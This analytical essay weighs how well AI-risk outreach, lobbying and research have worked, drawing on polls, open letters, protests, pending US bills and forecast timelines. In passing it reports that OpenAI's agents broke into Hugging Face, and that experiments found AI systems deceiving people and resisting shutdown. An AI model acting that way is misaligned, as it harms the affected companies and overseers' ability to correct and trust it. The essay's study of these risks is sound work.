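The Harvard audience became more worried, but nobody checked whether they then did anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to get people to act. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans concerned with AI safety, produced the paper with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. It notes that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement, and that few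 people ever searched the web for "AI extinction". Its explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble caring about a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives.

To see what might work better, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

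This method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if all of them work. It can't be used to tell whether the extinction messages worried people, and Hoes and Gilardi found that such messages do. The researchers also didn't observe anyone taking action. Their focus groups cast some doubt on the winning theme too, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue.

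A randomized trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

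The scores seem to be relative to the top theme, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers acted. The post also needs some caution because it credits Seismic with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60 percent. Still, extinction ranked at the bottom under two different methods in two countries, which is fairly strong evidence that it is a poor theme for getting the general public to sign and march.

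MIRI will accept nothing less than a halt, so it could fairly reply that a petition about the water used by data centers will not stop a superintelligence. Groups that would welcome ordinary regulation should take the tests more seriously, and they can afford to run their own. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted only $13,175 for recruiting participants for its message experiments.

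### Did outreach move the polls?

A poll can measure a change in opinion only if it repeats the same question, and few polls about extinction have done so. The longest series of repeated polls is about AI in general. Between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 to 52 percent. ChatGPT, the open letter calling for a pause and Yudkowsky's TIME article all came out in those months. The share then barely changed for two years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern was rising again by June 2026, especially among young adults, and that worry about jobs was growing.

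Concern about AI causing human extinction seems to have dipped after 2023. That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. In late 2024, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36 percent for all adults. The surveys may not be exactly comparable, but the drop suggests that the 2023 warnings did not keep people worried for long.

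Americans were already uneasy about AI before September 2026. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 46 percent expected AI to affect society negatively, 31 percent expected it to affect society positively, and 75 percent wanted more regulation. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI company, drew huge attention. About two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which linked the poll to warnings from industry figures. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

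These two polls asked different questions from the earlier ones, so they cannot show how much concern rose in September. The wording of a question greatly affects the answers. Earlier in 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that only 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The public has not adopted MIRI's remedy either. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

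Paid outreach such as MIRI's book probably explains only a small part of the increase. Among liberals, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points from 2023 to 2026. About a quarter of American adults, or roughly 65 million people, call themselves liberal, so the rise amounts to about 12 million people. MIRI's book probably sold tens of thousands of copies. Suppose, generously, that interviews with its authors drew 3 million views, each by a different liberal American, and that one viewer in ten became newly concerned. That would make 300,000 people, or 2.5 percent of the increase.

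Outreach may have done more indirectly, by giving journalists a story and a vocabulary to use when something happened. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Events and insiders have an advantage because news outlets cover them for free. In a discussion hosted by the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a pressing issue for the public. The magazine's data director compared this to abortion, where polls did not reveal how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

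Even a striking event needs someone to explain it. *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* criticizes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident for being aimed at regulators and business partners, and doubts that ordinary people had heard of the break-in. Outreach groups could help by preparing explanations in advance and spending money when the public is already paying attention.

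Donors may also deserve some credit for the insiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that the people they drew into the field found jobs at AI companies, universities and government agencies. If warnings from such people move the public more than a book does, that older spending may have been more effective outreach than it seemed. To measure the effect of newer outreach, a group could advertise in a random selection of cities, then poll people there and in other cities a month later.

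### Why liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

The average combines different trends among liberals and conservatives. From 2023 to 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

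Outreach might have helped to cause this, since the hosts who interviewed Soares or Yudkowsky included Ezra Klein and Hank Green, whose audiences lean left. But party politics fits the timing better. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI from 2021, when Joe Biden became president. By June 2025, five months into Donald Trump's second term and three months before the book was published, the parties were level at 50 and 51 percent (Pew, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). Each party seems to worry more about AI when the other holds the White House, and Trump has given his supporters another reason to worry less by promoting the industry.

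Concern about AI doesn't seem to be naturally liberal. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and behavior, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which also included other personal characteristics, explained only 8 percent of the differences in concern between people.

Party politics cannot explain everything, however. After a week of warnings in September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had also grown in Britain, where people have no stake in defending Trump. Most likely, events and warnings raised concern generally, while loyalty to a president who favors AI held it down among American conservatives. An experiment could test this by showing conservatives and liberals the same warning, delivered by a conservative speaker to half of them and by a liberal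 speaker to the rest.

If the speaker matters, outreach groups should spend their next dollar on getting a conservative pastor or retired general to speak to a conservative audience, rather than on another interview on a left-leaning program, where most of the audience is already concerned. The pastor or general would probably persuade fewer people per view, but those people would be harder to reach any other way, and they can press politicians who have little reason to listen to liberals.

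## Does outreach change decisions, and would lobbying or research do more?

Changing people's minds reduces the danger only if it leads an official, a legislature or a company to decide differently. The most prominent outreach since 2023 has been open letters, a published scenario, protests and MIRI's book, and each has left some trace in politics.

### The open letters of 2023

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading company paused that year, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was correcting an early version of the letter rather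 than agreeing to pause. Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act answered the letter publicly. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message, and urged American and European leaders to hold a summit on AI. The letter clearly prompted their response, since they named it as their reason for writing, but that response was itself only a letter.

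The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, released on May 30, 2023, made no specific request. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries acknowledged at the summit in November that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement probably helped, but Sunak had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April and had met the heads of the three companies six days before the statement's release.

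In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. One of his aides told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. No safety organization had paid for the film. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

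In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but the main AI bills now before Congress do not include such a ban.

### *AI 2027* and the cost of naming a year

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The authors were trying to make rapid AI progress feel real and did not propose a law.

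*AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. A race with China drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, so a reader who already saw AI as a contest could finish it more determined to win.

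The year in the title of *AI 2027* made the scenario memorable, but also easy to discredit. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people worried about doom should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 felt much as it had in mid-2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo himself expected events to take longer than in the scenario, and newspapers reported his revised forecast.

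The forecast later looked more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months had been too slow. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research in November 2026 by as much as the scenario had predicted for March 2027. The scenario was also about right on how far China would lag. In a discussion on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a reader pointed out that the scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026, and that a leading Chinese model released in October matched an American one from April.

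So far, the date has hurt the authors' credibility less than critics expected. The risk remains, because most people who saw the title will remember only the year. If 2027 ends without anything they recognize as superintelligence, an accurate account of research trends will not help the authors much.

### Protests, and a book in Congress

PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups that began in 2023, asks for an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. Its clearest success with officials came in Britain. In June 2025 its members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing a model without the safety information it had promised. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same accusation. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. PauseAI probably won the signatures more by asking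 lawmakers directly than by demonstrating.

In 2026, the American branch held a protest at the US Capitol and arranged for at least 60 people to meet congressional staff. One volunteer noticed little outside attention to the protest, although it encouraged the people who took part. The meetings were hard to judge because being polite is part of a staffer's job.

Evidence from other movements is more encouraging. The economist Andreas Madestam and three co-authors studied the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, by comparing places where it rained with places that had similar prospects for a large rally but stayed dry. Rain kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Protests can therefore change decisions. But the Tea Party drew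 hundreds of thousands of people on a single day and had a major party to work through, and AI safety protests have neither advantage.

MIRI's book appears to have influenced some legislators' thinking, but no vote or bill can be publicly traced to it. In late 2025, MIRI reported that various members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking", and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the past year. MIRI said it "remains to be seen" how much of this will lead to action. It did not name the members and has an interest in the book being seen as influential, and the members had good reason to be polite to an author's colleagues.

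Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, according to an anniversary review by Yudkowsky and colleagues. Sherman had been raising the prospect of machines smarter than people since the 2000s, so the book may have helped him make his case without changing his mind. A better test would be to ask lawmakers' offices, before and after sending them the book, which AI measures they would support.

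### Did the alarm provoke a backlash?

Some opponents of public outreach fear that frightening messages will alarm the AI industry as well as voters, and that the industry can afford to defeat any bill and the politicians who support it. In August 2025, investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favors one light federal law that would override state laws. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), by a member of ControlAI's staff, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two such groups.

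Leading the Future started a month before MIRI's book came out, when several states were already considering AI laws, which makes it less likely that outreach provoked the opposition. Companies fight costly rules even when there is no public campaign for them, so a quieter safety movement that lobbied for the same laws would probably have met similar opposition.

AI industry groups spent $27.9 million on the November 2026 midterm elections, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*. Two of the populist groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Hashim (2026) found that industry groups had done poorly, losing the only competitive race they entered, while pro-safety groups "won big". He expects members of Congress to fear the industry's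 money less as a result.

These victories are weaker evidence about the politics of AI than they seem, because Democrats won by wide margins almost everywhere and any group that mostly backed them would have done well. Hashim judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' success partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can name many major factors, and most of those people might have voted the same way without this one. The election is decent evidence that industry money does not automatically defeat regulation, but it does little to show that warnings about extinction win seats.

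Opponents of data centers won the most concrete decisions. Of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 40 went against the industry. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of US data centers. Many of these campaigns were about electricity bills and other local concerns. They may slow AI more than the pause letter did, although companies can build elsewhere.

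Outreach can also damage the movement's reputation. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that effective altruism, which also funds malaria nets, is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone, which many of its members do not believe. She wrote in October, when the Trump administration and the media were singling out effective altruism and AI safety. That could matter a great deal while Trump still has to sign any bill. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks insiders exaggerate the danger of involving the public. She also argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. That is a good reply to people who fear a clumsy law, but a weaker one to people who fear that AI safety will become one party's cause, because then there might be no law at all.

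### The bills now before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. None was law as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference | Main weakness |
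|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Relies on independent testing organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a model's release | Has no Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government testers inside companies and could limit how fast AI improves | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer, comes closest to what MIRI wants. It would let the regulator cap the growth of AI's capabilities and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

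Lawmakers had heard warnings for years, but Hashim and colleagues note that vague promises turned into bill text only within the past few months. The events of the summer and September seem to have prompted the change. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Earlier outreach may have helped politicians recognize what was happening, but nobody has found a way to separate its effect from that of the events.

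### What does it cost to persuade a lawmaker?

*You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) is a rare account of the output of direct lobbying, written by Samuel, who leads ControlAI's work in Canada. He has given more than 200 briefings since July 2025. He has personally briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 428 members of Parliament and senators, nearly a third, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 now publicly support ControlAI's statement.

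Suppose the whole effort cost $200,000, including salary, travel and colleagues' help:

- $200,000 ÷ 200 briefings = $1,000 per briefing
- $200,000 ÷ 40 supporters = $5,000 per supporter

Both prices would still look low if the true cost were twice as high. But some of the 40 might have signed anyway. According to *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, another group had been doing this work in Ottawa before ControlAI arrived, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also talk to governments. Samuel could also have spent his time on safety research, since he had been a senior safety scientist in Bengio's research group.

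A signature also does not commit a lawmaker to a particular bill, and party leaders have far more say than 40 sympathizers over what passes. At $5,000 each, signatures from a majority of the House of Commons would cost about $840,000. Winning that many binding votes would cost much more, since otherwise most industries could easily afford the laws they wanted. Signatures are cheap partly because lawmakers give up little by signing. And Canada could not stop American or Chinese companies by itself, so even a Canadian law would mainly help by encouraging an international agreement.

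There are signs that briefings can lead to further action. ControlAI has testified before four committees of the Canadian Parliament. It began briefing British lawmakers in September 2024, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had endorsed its statement, although staffers had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The House of Lords has since debated superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign's recruitment rate and staffing with those of other campaigns, allowing for each campaign's initial advantages. That is a sensible way to judge how efficiently ControlAI recruits supporters, but it is harder to measure what those supporters do afterwards.

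Lobbying, unlike books, is limited by the small number of lawmakers. If MIRI's book campaign cost $1 million, as assumed earlier, the same money would buy 1,000 briefings, more than two for every lawmaker in Canada. Most second briefings would achieve less than the first. A donor can therefore prefer lobbying for the first few hundred thousand dollars spent in a country and something else for the next million.

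### How outreach and lobbying help each other

Lawmakers rarely have time to study technical papers. ControlAI's British staff member notes that they typically have two to five staffers and must cover everything from bus services to national security. A briefing gives them the argument in half an hour, and they have more reason to make time for it when the public is concerned. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that politicians are very scared of public opinion, and especially of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks most people already want AI developed more carefully but do not yet consider it important enough. If he is right, outreach should now try to make the issue a higher priority for people who already agree.

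Outreach depends on lobbying in turn. One British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he could do about the problem, since he could "go home very aware" and still not know. Worried voters are in the same position unless someone has drafted a measure they can demand. The two can also work together. The 2023 extinction statement asked for no particular law, but ControlAI's British statement opens by citing it, so ControlAI can begin each briefing with the names of people lawmakers respect.

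American charity law makes it hard for MIRI to do both jobs itself. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a type of charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In a forum answer to Roko, a member of its communications staff confirmed that this status limits its work in Washington. Such a charity cannot support candidates, and lobbying cannot be a substantial part of its work. It can choose a clearer limit, which allows it to spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million. For a charity that spends $8 million a year, roughly MIRI's planned budget, the calculation is:

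$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $325,000 = $550,000

Only a quarter of that, $137,500, could go towards urging the public to press for particular legislation. But explaining a danger to officials without taking a position on specific legislation generally does not count as lobbying, so MIRI could pay for several campaigns the size of the Canadian one. A donor who wants to fund much more lobbying can give to a 501(c)(4) organization, which may lobby without limit, but the donation is not tax-deductible. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) reports that grassroots groups of both types are short of money, though the groups wrote most of their own descriptions.

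### What the same money would buy in research

$1 million pays for four technical researchers for a year, assuming each costs $250,000 in salary, computing and overheads. They might find a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, show that a popular method fails, or find nothing. The main attraction of research is that a useful result can spread to every AI company at little extra cost, but each company must still choose to use it.

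*The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum essay, argues that a lack of political will is now the main obstacle to AI safety. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the research organization Redwood Research, who once thought that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights but now feels that the field knows "a list of 40 things" companies could do about it. The essay also cites ratings of companies' safety practices by the nonprofit SaferAI. The best company scored 35 percent, while a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 percent. Closing that gap would require pressure or a law, but no new discovery.

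This is a good argument for spending more on adoption, but research is still needed. Even the imaginary best company would score well below full marks, and MIRI would say that methods which work on today's models may fail on a superintelligence. Lobbyists also rely on research for evidence. It took experiments to establish that AI systems sometimes deceive people or resist being shut down without anyone having programmed them to, and British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn this.

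Outreach and research have no common unit of comparison. Viewer-minutes measure attention and papers measure output, but a donor wants to know how much each kind of work reduces the chance of catastrophe. The best anyone can do is estimate how effective outreach would have to be to match research. Suppose $1 million of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and a strong law would lower it by ten percentage points. Then $1 million of outreach matches the research if it makes the law more likely by one in 100,000. If the law would lower the risk by only one percentage point, outreach must make it more likely by one in 10,000. All of these numbers are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse which option looks better.

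The expected date of superintelligence affects the comparison most. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, a student who enters the field now can do a decade of useful work, and discoveries can build on each other. Public concern may fade in that time, as it seems to have done after 2023. If superintelligence is one or two years away, a long research program will finish too late, but a law or an agreement to slow down could give it more time.

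### Is there still time for the slower routes?

Jurkovic thinks superintelligence is close enough to rule out most current outreach. His main evidence is a November 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on how far Anthropic has automated its own research. He considers early 2028 a plausible median date for superintelligence if no one deliberately slows AI down. He argues that if the leading company has not solved alignment when AI begins rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

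He therefore wants most non-technical staff to choose among three targets. They could press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. If an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in occurs within six months, they could lobby Congress or the Trump administration. For technical people outside the companies, Jurkovic favors measuring AI progress and investigating incidents, to provide evidence that would support a pause. He would also keep some people working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives anyway.

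The details of the pending bills support his worry about time. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect in September 2028, after his median date for superintelligence. Only the power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately.

But his dates have moved a lot. In late 2024, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AGI, roughly human-level general AI, in 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, and in November he moved it back to around the end of 2027. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how other experts also lengthened their estimates and then shortened them, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible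 within 6 to 12 months, but also that many skeptics remain. If the movement closed its slower projects every time the median fell, it would have to rebuild them when forecasts lengthened again.

The best reply to Jurkovic is that, even if his dates are right, all three of his targets respond to public pressure. Companies ignored the 2023 pause letter's request to stop voluntarily when few customers or voters cared. California's politicians face elections. After a major incident, Congress would act within days or weeks on whatever explanation and demands were already familiar, and nobody could make new ones familiar that quickly. Wiblin's point about the fear of blame also applies, because politicians can be blamed for ignoring a warning only if people know about it.

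This reply supports fast outreach aimed at those decisions, such as advertisements in California, videos ready for the next incident, and campaigns that get constituents to call a particular office. It gives little support to writing another book, because one started today would probably not reach shops before early 2028.
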